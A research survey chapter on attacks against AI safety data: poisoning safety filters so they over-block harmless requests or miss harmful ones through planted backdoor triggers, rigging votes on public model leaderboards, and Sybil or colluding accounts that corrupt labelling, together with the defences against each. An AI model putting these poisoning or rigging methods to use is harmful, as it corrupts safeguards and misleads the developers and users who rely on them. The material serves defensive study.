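In the refusal experiments, researchers planted harmful requests with compliant answers. An attacker can also do the opposite and teach a safety system to block harmless requests. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, tested this on a filter that checks requests before a chatbot answers them. When someone finds an attack that gets past the filter, a language model writes variations of it, and the developer trains the filter to flag them all. According to the paper, Anthropic uses this approach in some of its safeguards.

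The attacker submits a genuine attack with hidden instructions that lead the language model to write harmless questions instead of variations of the attack. The system then labels those questions as unsafe. Each submission produces about three training items, so the developer's software multiplies the attacker's influence. In the experiment, 18 submissions were enough to corrupt about 1% of a training set of 6,000 items.

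Without poisoning, the filter flagged almost none of the harmless questions. When the attacker targeted multiple-choice questions, it flagged every harmless question in that format. When the attacker targeted a subject, the filter flagged 98% of harmless questions about professional law but only 47% of those about high-school biology. Across five targeted subjects, it flagged an average of 77.8% of harmless questions, compared with 4.7% on other subjects. After an attack on requests that mentioned ChatGPT, the filter flagged 95% of them, but fewer than 12% of those that mentioned Claude or Gemini. A developer who checked only the overall false-alarm rate could easily miss a problem confined to one subject or company.

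Huang and colleagues used Meta's Llama Guard 4, so they don't show that the attack would work on Anthropic's system. They also measured a filter's false alarms rather than a chatbot's own refusals. The two would look much the same to a user if the product blocked every flagged request, but the experiment doesn't show how many mislabelled examples it would take to make the chatbot itself refuse.

A rise in refusals is poor evidence of an attack. Souly and colleagues gave Llama 100 harmless questions that sounded dangerous. The original model refused 6, a version given further training without planted examples refused 29, and the version with the backdoor refused 39. Most of the rise therefore occurred without poisoning, and chance could explain the difference of ten between the last two versions.

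### Test items that favour one model

All these experiments changed training data, so they don't measure how planted items would affect a test, but the direct effect on a score is easy to calculate. Suppose two models each fail on 30% of a test with 775 items, the size of the final set from Tensor Trust. If a contributor adds 40 items on which only the second model fails, the second model's failure rate rises to 33.4% and the first model's falls to 28.5%. The unchanged models now appear to differ by 4.9 percentage points.

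Here a larger dataset does dilute the attack. In a test ten times as large, the same 40 items would create a gap of only 0.5 points. Each item counts equally towards the score, so the attacker needs to control a share of the items rather than a fixed number.

Someone who can query both models could find such items by trying many attacks and submitting only those that beat the rival model. Honest contributors can create the same bias if they develop their attacks against just one model. Tensor Trust's two-out-of-three rule would exclude items aimed at a single model.

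### When one person poisons and another attacks

One person can plant an example that benefits another. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on machine learning, uses "collusion" to mean that one party's attack makes another party's easier. Unlike raters who agree on their answers, the two parties may do entirely different things at different times.

A backdoor is the simplest case. A contributor could plant it while working on a labelling platform, without ever using the product, and sell the trigger to someone with no labelling account who uses the finished model a year later. In Huang and colleagues' other experiments, poisoned submissions made the filter miss up to 96% of harmful requests when the later user knew what to include, which shows how useful such a trigger could be.

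Most of the 28 papers on poisoning that Duddu and colleagues reviewed concern privacy or unequal treatment of different groups. Poisoning can make a model memorise unusual records or increase the difference between how it responds to training data and to new data. A second party can then query the trained model to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, or to recover part of that record. In safety work, the record might be a private conversation that a user let the company use.

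Poisoning helps with only some later attacks. Duddu and colleagues predict that it would make a model harder to copy through its answers, because the copy would learn the rare cases badly.

A platform that looks only for accounts with matching answers would miss this kind of cooperation, because the second party never submits any data. To detect it, the developer would have to connect a strange prompt in the finished product with examples that a contributor submitted months earlier, which is possible only if the developer recorded who supplied them.

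## Vote rigging on public model rankings

Someone who rigs a public ranking of AI models can check the result on a web page, whereas someone who plants a backdoor may wait months to learn whether it works. The best-known ranking belongs to Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), which analyses the site's votes, anyone can write a prompt, and the platform sends it to two models it chooses. The visitor reads both replies without knowing which models wrote them, then votes for one, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names after the vote.

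Arena uses all the votes to give each model a Bradley–Terry score, with the same formula that developers use to train reward models. A high score is good publicity for a developer, and the ranking has also made Arena valuable. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to the Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026). Arena earns money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other companies.

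The votes matter for safety as well as for publicity. Arena has released some of them, and researchers have used data from open platforms to train and test reward models (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024, *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*). A vote cast to promote one model can therefore become a training label for another. IT之家 reports that Arena has also begun to rank models on alignment, including whether they falsely claim to have finished a task.

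### Recognising a model from its replies

To promote a particular model, an attacker has to recognize that model's replies. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) first asked "Who are you?", which identified every model they tested more than 90% of the time. But Arena discards votes when a reply contains a model's name, so they also trained simple classifiers on the words each model tends to use. They collected 50 replies per model to each of several hundred prompts. With the best prompts, the classifiers could tell most target models from the others more than 95% of the time. Building the classifiers cost about $440.

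That accuracy is less impressive on a site with many models. The tests used equal numbers of replies from the target and from other models, but in a ranking of 129 models, a given model appears in only about 1.6% of battles, as Arena calls its comparisons. Out of 10,000 battles, about 155 would include the target, and the classifier would recognise it in 147. If it wrongly identified the target in 5% of the other battles, it would produce about 490 false alarms. Votes based on false alarms would be spread across many models and mostly cancel out, but they would use up the attacker's allowance and might attract attention.

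A developer that wants to promote its own model can recognize that model's responses more easily, because it can keep a record of everything the model writes or train the model to leave a hidden statistical mark in its text.

### Why votes on other models help

The obvious way to raise a model's ranking on Chatbot Arena is to vote for it whenever it appears and skip all other battles. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is slow. With 190 models, any one model appears in about 1% of battles, so casting 100 votes for it takes about 9,500 battles. The paper proposes voting in every battle instead, which works because each model's Bradley–Terry score depends on its opponents' scores.

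Take a target T, a rival R one place above it, and a weaker model C. T has won 60 of its 100 battles against C, and R has won 62 of its 100. T and R have never met. In this simple case, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of wins divided by losses:

- T − C = log(60/40) = 0.41
- R − C = log(62/38) = 0.49

R therefore ranks first. The attacker now votes for C in four new battles between R and C, which reduces R's lead over C to

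log(62/42) = 0.39.

T moves into first place without taking part in any of the new battles. If T and R had also met 100 times, with R winning 51, the attacker would need seven votes instead of four.

On the real site, the same links connect more than a hundred models. One version of the attack by Min and colleagues uses the full record of past votes to calculate which vote in each battle would most help the target. Another estimates this from the public scores alone. Both versions require recognising all the models, which is harder than recognising one. In a test with 25 models, their classifier identified the right one about 79% of the time.

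### How many votes a place costs

Min and colleagues tested these attacks offline by adding simulated votes to about 1.7 million real ones covering 129 models. In their main demonstration, Phi-3-small, a small Microsoft model, rose 15 places when the attacker voted in every battle, compared with one place when the new votes followed the usual pattern. The demonstration used about 27,000 new votes, an average of 1,800 per place. They also write that hundreds of votes can improve a model's ranking, but that can apply only to small moves past closely matched rivals.

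When the attacker cast 20,000 rigged votes and could identify every model, voting only for the target raised its rank by an average of about four places across several models, and voting in every battle raised it by about ten. When the attacker couldn't identify the models in half of the battles, voting in every battle still gained four to six places, while voting only for the target gained three at most. Voting in every battle gained five or six places even when the platform never showed the target.

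Min and colleagues say that the simple method can need more than 10,000 votes to gain one place. Huang, Nasr and colleagues give much lower figures, but the two teams count differently. Min and colleagues count every battle as a vote, while Huang, Nasr and colleagues separate votes for the target from all the battles the attacker has to open. The next table gives results from Huang, Nasr and colleagues' simulations, also based on about 1.7 million votes.

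| Change in rank | Votes for the target | Battles opened |
|---|---|---|
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |

A hundred or so votes can be enough to move a model up near the bottom of the ranking because models there have few votes. The model in 129th place had 2,443. If its battles were evenly matched, 126 extra wins would raise its score by about 17 points on Arena's scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The same number of wins would add only about 0.6 points to the score of a model with 77,509 votes, as the third-place model had at the time.

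Even fewer votes can change a ranking when two models are nearly tied. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found that adding nine votes to 57,477 from Arena changed which model ranked first. Flipping three existing votes had the same effect, although an ordinary visitor can't do that. These results mainly show that the top two models were too close to separate. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues counted a reordering only if the new lead exceeded the statistical uncertainty, they needed 13 times as many edits on average across their datasets. An attacker would therefore gain much less from a few votes if a ranking reported close models as tied.

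Larger rankings are also harder to move because honest votes dilute false ones, as honest data does in a safety test. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found that the number of false votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of honest ones. They added up to 10,000 false votes to about 100,000 votes on 55 models, which raised some models by 20 places. Arena's main text ranking now has more than five million votes, so the same share would be about 500,000 false votes. Some of Arena's specialised rankings, such as those for code and search, are still close to the size of the dataset in the study.

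### Careless votes and honest votes

Careless voters can also change a ranking, but not in any chosen direction. Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of about 55,000 votes with random ones and tracked three models. One rose five places, another fell five, and the third didn't move. When they instead made 10% of the votes favour the model they were tracking, each of the three rose at least four places.

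An attacker may be able to raise a model's rank without casting any false votes. Fleisig and colleagues simulated visitors who voted honestly but wrote all their prompts in a language that suited the target model. Extra prompts in Hungarian raised one model from 33rd place to 18th, and prompts in Croatian raised another from 38th to 23rd. As few as 500 prompts could change a rank. Choosing prompts by subject or difficulty also worked, and would be harder for Arena to notice.

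The researchers also tested an attack that requires the ability to enter models in the ranking. Adding ten copies of a model that often loses to the target but beats the target's rivals raised some targets by as much as 15 places. Combining the copies with chosen prompts raised one model by 45 places.

These methods would have different effects on a model later trained on the votes. An attacker who votes in every battle often has to prefer the weaker model, so many of the labels would be wrong, on whatever subjects the attacker used, and would add general noise to the training data, much as a spammer's do. Honest votes on chosen prompts would add correct labels but make one language or subject far too common. Fleisig and colleagues note that the prompts could also bias later tests that reuse them.

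### What the defences achieve

Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked on defences with the platform's developers, who already used bot detection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and who were adding logins and further tests for bots. They write the cost of an attack as

⌈N/m⌉ × (cost of an account) + N × (cost of an action) + (cost of the classifier),

where N is the number of battles or votes the attack needs, m is the number each account can make, and the brackets mean rounding up. With no defences, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing, so the total is little more than the $440 for the classifier.

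Logins make accounts harder to create, and rate limits lower m. If each account could take part in only 50 battles, the 206,000 battles in the table would take 4,120 accounts, and Min and colleagues' 27,000 votes would take 540 accounts. A limit of 50 battles a day is much weaker, because 18 accounts could cast 27,000 votes in a month. The protection also depends on what a login requires. An email address is easy to get, and a login isn't proof of personhood, which would have to show that each account belongs to a different person.

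Another option is to ignore prompts that someone has used before. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that this would add about $2.20 per battle, because the attacker would need to train a new classifier for every prompt. Moving a model from fifth place to first would then cost more than $450,000. However, Min and colleagues trained one classifier on thousands of prompts and found that their attack still worked with prompts that were not in the training data. An attacker who did the same would avoid most of the extra cost.

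Arena could also look for suspicious votes. The next table summarises the measured effects of several methods, all in simulations.

| Defence | Effect | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend accounts that make the same choice 100 times in a row | Removed 80% of the gain from voting only for the target and skipping other battles (Min and colleagues) | The attacker can vote at random in other battles |
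| Compare each account's votes with those of ordinary users | Detected attackers who voted at random in battles without the target (Huang, Nasr and colleagues) | The attacker can follow the public ranking in those battles |
| Publish slightly altered scores | Detected attackers who followed the public ranking (Huang, Nasr and colleagues) | Larger alterations catch more attackers but make the ranking less accurate |
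| Discard wins by a model with less than a 30% chance of winning | Reduced the gain from voting in every battle from nine or ten places to six or seven (Min and colleagues) | Also discards honest votes |
| Give less weight to wins by low-ranked models | Reduced the largest gain from adding copies of models from 15 places to 8 (Fleisig and colleagues) | The average gain rose slightly |

Comparing an account's votes with those of ordinary users is the most promising of these for catching individual accounts, but an attacker can weaken it by casting some normal votes. When Min and colleagues made about 20% of the attacker's votes normal, the detection rate fell to 20% and the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain. Their method that uses only the public scores was hard to detect even without the normal votes. Rate limits also make the comparison harder, because they can force an attacker to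 spread votes over hundreds of accounts, which leaves Arena only a few votes per account to examine.

Discarding surprising votes would seriously distort the rankings. Suppose honest voters prefer one model to another in 75% of battles. The filter would throw out the other 25%, so the stronger model would appear to win every time, exaggerating the gap between them. It would also be hard to correct a new model's score if it started too low, because the model's wins over higher-rated models would no longer count.

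Agreement with other voters is also a poor guide to whether a voter is honest. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions, with clear instructions and as much time as they wanted. The students' agreement never exceeded 0.27 on Fleiss's kappa and sometimes fell below zero, so a voter who disagrees with the majority may well be honest. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing voters' overall rankings of the models instead, since people tend to agree more about those than about individual replies.

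The attack that uses only honest votes would pass most of these checks. To limit it, Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into groups and giving each group equal weight. A flood of Hungarian prompts would then change only the Hungarian part of the score. But a language with very few ordinary prompts would count as much as English, so a few hundred votes might be enough to control its part of the score. Arena could reduce this risk by leaving out groups with too few prompts.

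### Evidence from the live site

All the gains in rank reported so far come from simulations, because the researchers didn't want to corrupt the real ranking. The simulations leave out some of Arena's defences, so an attack on the live site would probably need more votes than the simulated attacks did.

Two teams tried parts of an attack on Arena. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues used a script to send 100 prompts to the site and vote on each pair of replies. The script got past both bot detectors that Arena used at the time. It voted only for ties, which bring the scores of unequal models slightly closer, but 100 ties among about two million votes would have made almost no difference. Min and colleagues collected replies to their prompts from the site, and their classifier correctly identified the model behind 328 of 360. Those replies came from only three models, so the result doesn't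 show how well the classifier would recognise the others.

No confirmed case of successful rigging has emerged from this research. When Huang, Nasr and colleagues published their paper in January 2025, Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. Arena's statement is weak evidence that none had occurred, because the best attacks in the simulations were also the hardest to detect.

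Prediction markets now give people outside AI companies a financial reason to rig votes. Castle, a company that sells bot detection, describes a Polymarket bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026 in *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*. The bet pays out according to Arena's text ranking at noon Eastern Time on December 31. A similar bet for June 2026 had a trading volume of $1.81 million, according to Struct's *Will Meta have a #1 AI model this year*. A bettor could profit from false votes even if Arena removes them after the deadline.

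Castle describes a recent case from music, in which a song briefly topped Spotify's daily US chart in June 2026 while people were betting on whether it would. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth, but the betting site had already settled the bet. There is no public proof that anyone who placed a bet was behind the streams.

An anonymous forum user claimed to have manipulated Arena's ranking with a voting script and won thousands of dollars in bets, but this remains unconfirmed. Arena's operator replied that a simple script would not be enough, and that voters might not notice when the site filtered out their votes. If the operator is right, the user could have cast thousands of votes that never counted and won the bets by luck.

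Arena's defences have changed since the early studies, and outsiders can't easily measure how well they work now. In November 2026, Fleisig and colleagues wrote that such rankings had some protection against false votes, such as bot detection, but that they knew of no protection against chosen prompts or added copies of models.

### Developers who test many versions

A developer can also improve its ranking without false votes by privately testing many versions of a model and releasing the one that does best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which is mainly about this practice, reports that Meta had as many as 27 private models on the site in the month before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues did not investigate vote rigging, so their findings aren't evidence of it.

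Private testing can inflate a score because some versions do well by luck. If a developer tests 27 equally good versions and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average, even if every voter is honest. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that this bias disappears quickly as new votes arrive. Doubling the number of votes would halve the excess to about 10 points. LMArena also said it would state explicitly that every developer may test several versions. This would make access more equal but wouldn't remove the bias, and large companies can afford to build more versions.

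Some of the authors had an interest in the outcome. Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, points out that they disclosed submitting their own models to the site and said this experience had led to the study.

Developers can tune a model to suit the voters, as Meta did with Llama 4. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* describes how Meta entered an experimental version that reached second place on Arena. Its replies were expressive and full of emojis, and users found that the public version lacked this style. Meta had labelled the entry experimental, but many people assumed it was the model they could download. The votes were probably sincere, so no check on voters would have caught the problem. Arena could have prevented the confusion by ranking only the version Meta released.

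Private testing could make vote rigging easier. Singh and colleagues note that Arena tells developers when testing begins and which alias their model will have. New models also appear much more often than others. In Zhao and colleagues' test of 100 prompts, two models released two days after the test each wrote about 10% of the replies. At that rate, someone promoting one of them would encounter it in about one battle in five, instead of one in 95.

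## Tests of methods that find bad contributors from their labels

A developer that collects safety data can compare each account's labels with everyone else's, much as Arena can with votes. Researchers have tested several such methods, mostly by adding simulated cheats to real data. The methods are fairly good at catching people who submit many bad labels from one account, but much worse at catching people who lie rarely or divide the work among many accounts.

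### Judging the user as well as the message

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) introduced a test called SafetyMix. They took messages that crowdworkers had labelled safe or unsafe and assigned them to simulated users. One type of user, the helper, labels every message correctly, and the other six types are trolls. In each troll test, half the users were helpers and half were trolls of a single type. The researchers trained a classifier on 200 messages, about ten per user, and tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled ones. The error rate gives equal weight to safe and unsafe messages, so guessing would produce an error rate of 50%.

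The simplest filter trains a model on part of the data, predicts the labels of the rest, and removes each item whose label differs from the prediction. A user-level filter removes everything from a user whose labels differ from the predictions too often. The most successful method combined the two, first removing the worst users and then the suspicious items from the remaining users.

| User type | What the user submits | Error with no filter | Item removal | User and item removal |
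|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | Ordinary messages, correct labels | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Troll | Ordinary messages, 80% of labels reversed | 31% | 19% | 12% |
| Master troll | Subtle messages, 80% of labels reversed | 29% | 18% | 11% |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary messages, 80% of labels random | 16% | 8% | 8% |
| Safe troll | Mixed messages, always "safe" | 21% | 20% | 10% |
| Unsafe troll | Mixed messages, always "unsafe" | 22% | 21% | 10% |
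| Gaslight troll | Only subtle unsafe messages, always "safe" | 21% | 31% | 28% |

Against ordinary trolls, the combined filter came fairly close to the 8% error that remained when the researchers removed all the troll data themselves, but it also removed a lot of good data. Its recall, the share of troll examples that it removed, was 83%, but its precision, the share of removed examples that came from trolling, was only 54%. For every 100 troll examples in the data, it removed about 83, along with about 71 good ones. That loss is reasonable when half of the users are trolls, but few platforms are likely to have that many.

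Gaslight trolls defeated every filter. Item removal found only 12% of their examples, and 71% of what it removed was good data. The filter learns what "safe" means from the same data it is checking. Half of that data is subtle abuse labelled as safe, and SafetyMix's helpers write only ordinary messages, so the data has no correctly labelled subtle examples to offset the trolls' examples.

But this can't be the whole explanation, because the error rose to 38% even when removing whole users eliminated 63% of the gaslight trolls' examples and no others. Ju and colleagues suspect that the one-sided labels are part of the problem, but they don't establish this. A developer could try adding some subtle examples labelled by its own staff, an approach the SafetyMix experiments did not test.

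In 2023, Ilagan proposed having several users label each message, so that a gaslight troll's "safe" label would be only one of five. The statistical model then uses only the labels, so subtle wording can't directly affect its results. But Ilagan simulated only users who reversed labels or answered at random, and did not compare the method with the SafetyMix filters. The gaslight result is therefore still a warning for collections where only the writer of a message labels it.

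Ju and colleagues also tried a user-level score on 527 real messages to Meta's BlenderBot 3, and it found bad messages more accurately than an item-level score did. However, the bad messages were rude, irrelevant or nonsensical messages rather than false labels, and Meta's later analysis suggested that many rude users vote honestly.

### What splitting an account does

One of the SafetyMix filters gives each item a score that depends partly on its author:

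score = α × (trust in this item) + (1 − α) × (average trust in the user's other items).

Trust in an item is the probability that a model trained on other data gives to the user's label. Suppose α is 0.5 and a helper and a troll each submit an item with a trust of 0.6. If the helper's other items average 0.9 and the troll's average 0.2, the two items score 0.75 and 0.40, so the developer can tell the helper from the troll.

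Suppose the troll submits every item from a new account. Each account has no other items to average, so the developer has only the 0.6. If the developer replaces the missing average with a standard value for newcomers, a troll's new account gets the same value as an honest person's.

The combined filter loses its advantage in the same way. When each account labels only one item, the share of its labels that differ from the prediction is either 0% or 100%, so removing the account is the same as removing the item. The expected error against ordinary trolls is then about 19% instead of 12%. To do this in a test the size of SafetyMix, the trolls would need about 100 accounts instead of ten.

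Partial splitting also helps the attacker. In the next table's example, a model disagrees with 20% of an honest user's labels and 60% of a troll's, and the developer removes any account with more than 40% disagreement.

| Items per account | Troll accounts removed | Honest accounts removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% |
| 3 | 65% | 10% |
| 10 | 83% | 3% |
| 30 | 98% | 0.3% |

A developer could refuse to use data from accounts with fewer than 30 items. Each false account would then take more effort to run, but the developer would also discard the work of honest people who contribute little.

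Some aggregation methods may give more weight to answers from accounts that complete few tasks. *RCTD*, by Jin, Gong and colleagues, describes a concern that "intelligent" Sybil accounts will exploit this by deliberately completing only a few.

### Correcting people who always lie

Ilagan simulated 50 users and 200 messages. Five randomly chosen users labelled each message, so each user gave about 20 labels. Trolls made up 50% or 90% of the users. They either reversed labels or answered at random on 80% or 95% of their items, while honest users made mistakes on 5% of theirs. The model estimated each user's error rates and used them to infer the correct labels.

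When 90% of the users were trolls who reversed 95% of their labels, the model recovered the correct labels with high accuracy and always beat a majority vote. When the same number of trolls answered at random on 95% of their items, the model did badly, sometimes worse than a majority vote.

The model can reverse the labels of people who nearly always lie, but the random trolls were right on about 52.5% of their items, so their labels contained almost no information. With 45 trolls among 50 users, about 58% of the messages would have no honest labeller. No method that looks only at labels could do much to recover the correct labels for those messages.

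An attacker could also exploit Ilagan's assumption that most messages are safe. If 60 of 200 messages are unsafe, adding 81 more unsafe messages would put them in the majority. The model would then swap the safe and unsafe labels and classify honest users as trolls. If the messages are a chatbot's replies, the attacker could provoke it into producing the extra unsafe ones. A few labels from a trusted reviewer would reveal the swap.

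A saboteur could also exploit this correction by reversing the labels on ordinary messages and labeling messages on one chosen subject honestly. The model would learn to reverse all the saboteur's labels, including the honest ones.

Splitting accounts is a problem here too. Ilagan's model requires at least twice as many messages as users, so 200 messages allow at most 100 users. Ilagan found that even below that limit, spreading the same number of labels over more users made the results worse.

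The model also can't use anyone who has given only one kind of label. Dropping them would remove a troll who always answers "safe", but also some honest people. If 10% of messages are unsafe, about one honest user in 20 would label all 20 of their messages as safe.

### Accounts that answer alike

Most methods for combining labels assume that workers answer independently, as Song, Liu and Zhang point out in *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks*. A developer can instead look for accounts whose answers are too similar.

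KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen (2014), in *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing*, had the unusual advantage of a real dataset in which some people had admitted to copying. It contained ratings of 20 products by 123 people, about 30% of whom had colluded in groups of two to 11. The colluders wanted to get paid without doing the work, and they changed some of the copied ratings slightly to avoid detection.

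The method subtracts each product's average rating from each person's rating of it, then measures how similar the results are for each pair of people. It flags pairs whose similarity exceeds 0.85 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Recall was 94.7% and precision was 85.7%. These rates imply that it flagged 42 people, including six who had not admitted to colluding, though some of the six may have done so.

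Using the same threshold on a large platform could flag many more innocent people, because each person has more chances to resemble someone else. If all six were innocent and each pair remained equally likely to match, about 45% of honest people in a pool of 1,000 would match someone. Collecting more ratings per person reduces the problem. In a simulation with 1,000 people who each rated 1,000 items, the method flagged no innocent people.

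The method would probably miss saboteurs who coordinated on only a few items. If they agreed on one rating in twenty and answered the rest independently, their average similarity would be roughly 0.05, far below the threshold.

Yuan and colleagues' method groups accounts that tend to give the same answers, then checks each group's majority answers to about ten gold questions. Testing groups takes far fewer gold questions than testing every worker separately. But a group of false accounts will pass if most of its members answer the gold questions correctly. Yuan and colleagues do not address these strategic attackers, and suggest using other information, such as user profiles, to find them.

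They also caught a real attack on the crowdsourcing platform ChinaCrowds. The method flagged seven of the first ten workers on a task, with 100% recall and 85.7% precision. Six of the seven used the same bank account. The seventh was apparently one of the four honest workers, so even in this successful test the method wrongly flagged a quarter of them. A search for shared bank accounts would have found the same six workers without flagging the seventh.

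Preference data are a hard case for this method because annotators usually choose between only two options, so two people who pick at random will agree half the time. In Yuan and colleagues' simulations with two options, precision was 84% and recall 83%, and both improved as the number of options grew.

Similarity methods also need accounts that have judged the same items, so they can't work if each comparison has only one label. Yuan and colleagues' formula gives two accounts a similarity of 0.13 if they agreed on the only question they shared, and 0.86 if they shared ten and agreed on all of them. On a platform that assigns three random raters from a pool of 1,000 to each of 10,000 items, two accounts would share only 0.06 items on average. Random assignment makes it harder for an attacker to win votes, but it also hides the attacker's accounts from this kind of check.

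FoolsGold, a defence for federated learning, does not need shared items because it compares how participants change the model. It reduces the influence of participants whose updates repeatedly point in nearly the same direction, assuming that data from honest people vary more than data from one attacker's accounts. A developer could apply the same rule to preference data by adding up the changes that each rater's labels make to the reward model. But honest raters should mostly push a safety model in the same direction, towards refusing dangerous requests, so similarity would be a weaker sign of an attack. The rule also does nothing about a saboteur with a single account, because it relies on similarity between accounts.

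Timing and mutual ratings can link accounts too. Accounts that always start work within a minute of one another, or that keep approving one another's replies, are worth investigating. But honest people also produce such patterns, as rivals in Tensor Trust probably did.

### Attacks that earn trust first

A saboteur who always contradicts honest raters is easy to detect. *Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents a subtler attack on the Dawid–Skene method, which gives more weight to raters whose answers seem reliable. The false accounts agree with honest raters on items whose results they can't change, and give false answers only on items where honest raters are divided.

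Suppose that three honest raters each have a weight of 1.4 and that a false account has earned a weight of 2.2.

- If all three honest raters say "harmful", they have a total weight of 4.2. The false account can't outvote them, so it agrees and improves its record.
- If they split two to one, "harmful" leads by only 1.4. The false account votes "safe" and wins.

A successful lie also makes the false account look reliable and the two honest raters who said "harmful" look wrong, as it does under a simple majority vote.

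Ratings on a numerical scale have a similar weakness. In *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) used a dataset in which 38 people had rated the emotion in 700 texts from −100 to 100, with ten ratings per text. The researchers added four false accounts, which together gave one false rating to each of 60 targeted texts. They report an average error of 93.69, which is a squared distance, so the combined ratings typically moved by about 10 points.

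In a plain average of eleven ratings, the false rating would have to be about 106 points from the honest average to have that effect. Weighting people by their apparent reliability therefore gave little protection. The false accounts agreed with honest raters on texts whose results they could hardly change, which increased their weight on other texts. False accounts that gave random ratings did much less damage, so a platform that can tolerate a given number of spammers may not tolerate the same number of saboteurs.

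Fang and colleagues also propose two defences and report that these substantially reduced the errors. One removes workers who seem to have too much influence on the result. The other divides each item's raters into groups, calculates a weighted average for each group and takes the median of these averages. A single false account can then distort only one group, but an attacker with accounts in more than half of the groups could still control the median.

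Both attacks are easier to carry out in theory than on a labelling platform. Miao and colleagues assume that the attacker can see every honest label. Fang and colleagues consider that case and one where the attacker sees only some of the labels. Most raters can't see other people's answers, but they can often guess which replies people will disagree about.

An attacker can also hide by having each account submit mostly honest comparisons. The filters that researchers tried on poisoned preference data generally judged each comparison separately and often missed false ones. Even these unreliable flags could be useful if the developer counted them for each account. Suppose a filter flags 10% of honest comparisons and 20% of false ones, and every account submits 500 comparisons.

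| How the attacker places 800 false comparisons | Flags per false account | Flags per honest account |
|---|---|---|
| 400 in each of 2 accounts | about 90 | about 50 |
| 80 in each of 10 accounts | about 58 | about 50 |
| 20 in each of 40 accounts | about 52 | about 50 |

Chance alone would make an honest account's count vary by about 7 in either direction, so 90 flags would stand out but 52 would not. With ten accounts, the developer might suspect some of them but would also accuse many honest raters.

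### Honest people who disagree together

Some honest raters disagree with the majority for good reasons. Speakers of a dialect may know that a phrase is friendly when others think it is an insult, or recognise a threat that others miss. They will often agree with one another and disagree with everyone else, as colluders would.

Suppose that such a group judges 30% of the messages differently. A model trained mainly on other people's labels disagrees with 80% of the group's labels on those messages and 20% on the rest, or 38% overall. If each person labels ten messages, a developer who removes anyone with more than 40% disagreement will remove about 32% of the group but only 3% of other honest raters. With 30 messages each, the developer will still remove about a third of the group, but only 0.3% of other honest raters. The next model will then be trained on fewer of the group's labels and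 may disagree with its members even more.

SafetyMix's helpers all label messages correctly by a single standard, and Ilagan's honest users differ only through random mistakes. The error rates in these tests therefore don't show whether a filter treats different groups of honest people fairly.

Similarity methods can also single out minorities. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues subtract the average rating, which removes most of what the majority has in common but leaves much of what a minority shares. They acknowledge that people with very similar preferences may trigger a false alarm, but argue that this becomes unlikely when people rate many unrelated products. The argument is weaker for safety labels, because one moral or cultural view can affect how a person labels hundreds of messages.

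KhudaBukhsh and colleagues replace a suspected group with one rater who holds its average opinion, instead of deleting the group's ratings. On their real data, this reduced the typical distortion of a product's average rating from 5.3% to 0.7%. If the group is honest, its opinion is still included, but its 11 members count as one rater.

Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared opinions. If two honest people each independently get 5% of clear-cut items wrong, they will both be wrong on only about one in 400. Two accounts that make the same five mistakes in 100 clear-cut items have probably copied. This check would protect an honest minority from a false accusation of copying, but it would also miss saboteurs who lied only on disputed items.

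## Identity checks, reputation and audits

A filter that uses only labels can flag ten honest people who agree as one person with ten accounts. A platform can try to tell these cases apart by checking who is behind each account. But a saboteur can submit malicious examples from a single genuine account, so the platform also has to review the work.

### Phone checks and the Waze experiment

Phone and email checks rely on each new number or address taking some money or effort to get. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, tested Waze, a navigation app that estimates traffic from its users' phones. A simple script could register 1,000 accounts in a day. The latest version of the app required a code sent by text message, but an attacker could avoid this by using an older version of Waze's interface or disposable phone numbers.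 The researchers also worked out how the app communicated with Waze and replaced the phones with small programs. A single server ran 1,000 simulated cars on 2% of its processing power.

They drove these cars at 15 mph along a remote Texas highway at night, after checking that no real users were within miles. A traffic jam appeared on Waze's map within five minutes and stayed for the rest of the hour.

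In another test, three slow simulated cars passed the same spot every ten minutes while two others, standing in for honest drivers, passed at high speed. The false jam lasted for all 50 minutes. The researchers inferred that Waze gave extra weight to the larger group:

reported speed = (M × speed of the larger group + m × average speed of all cars) / (M + m),

where M and m are the numbers of cars in the larger and smaller groups. If three cars report 10 mph and two report 65 mph, the plain average is 32 mph, but this formula gives about 19. The formula discounts one faulty phone among many good ones, but it helps an attacker who outnumbers the honest drivers, just as extra raters do in a majority vote.

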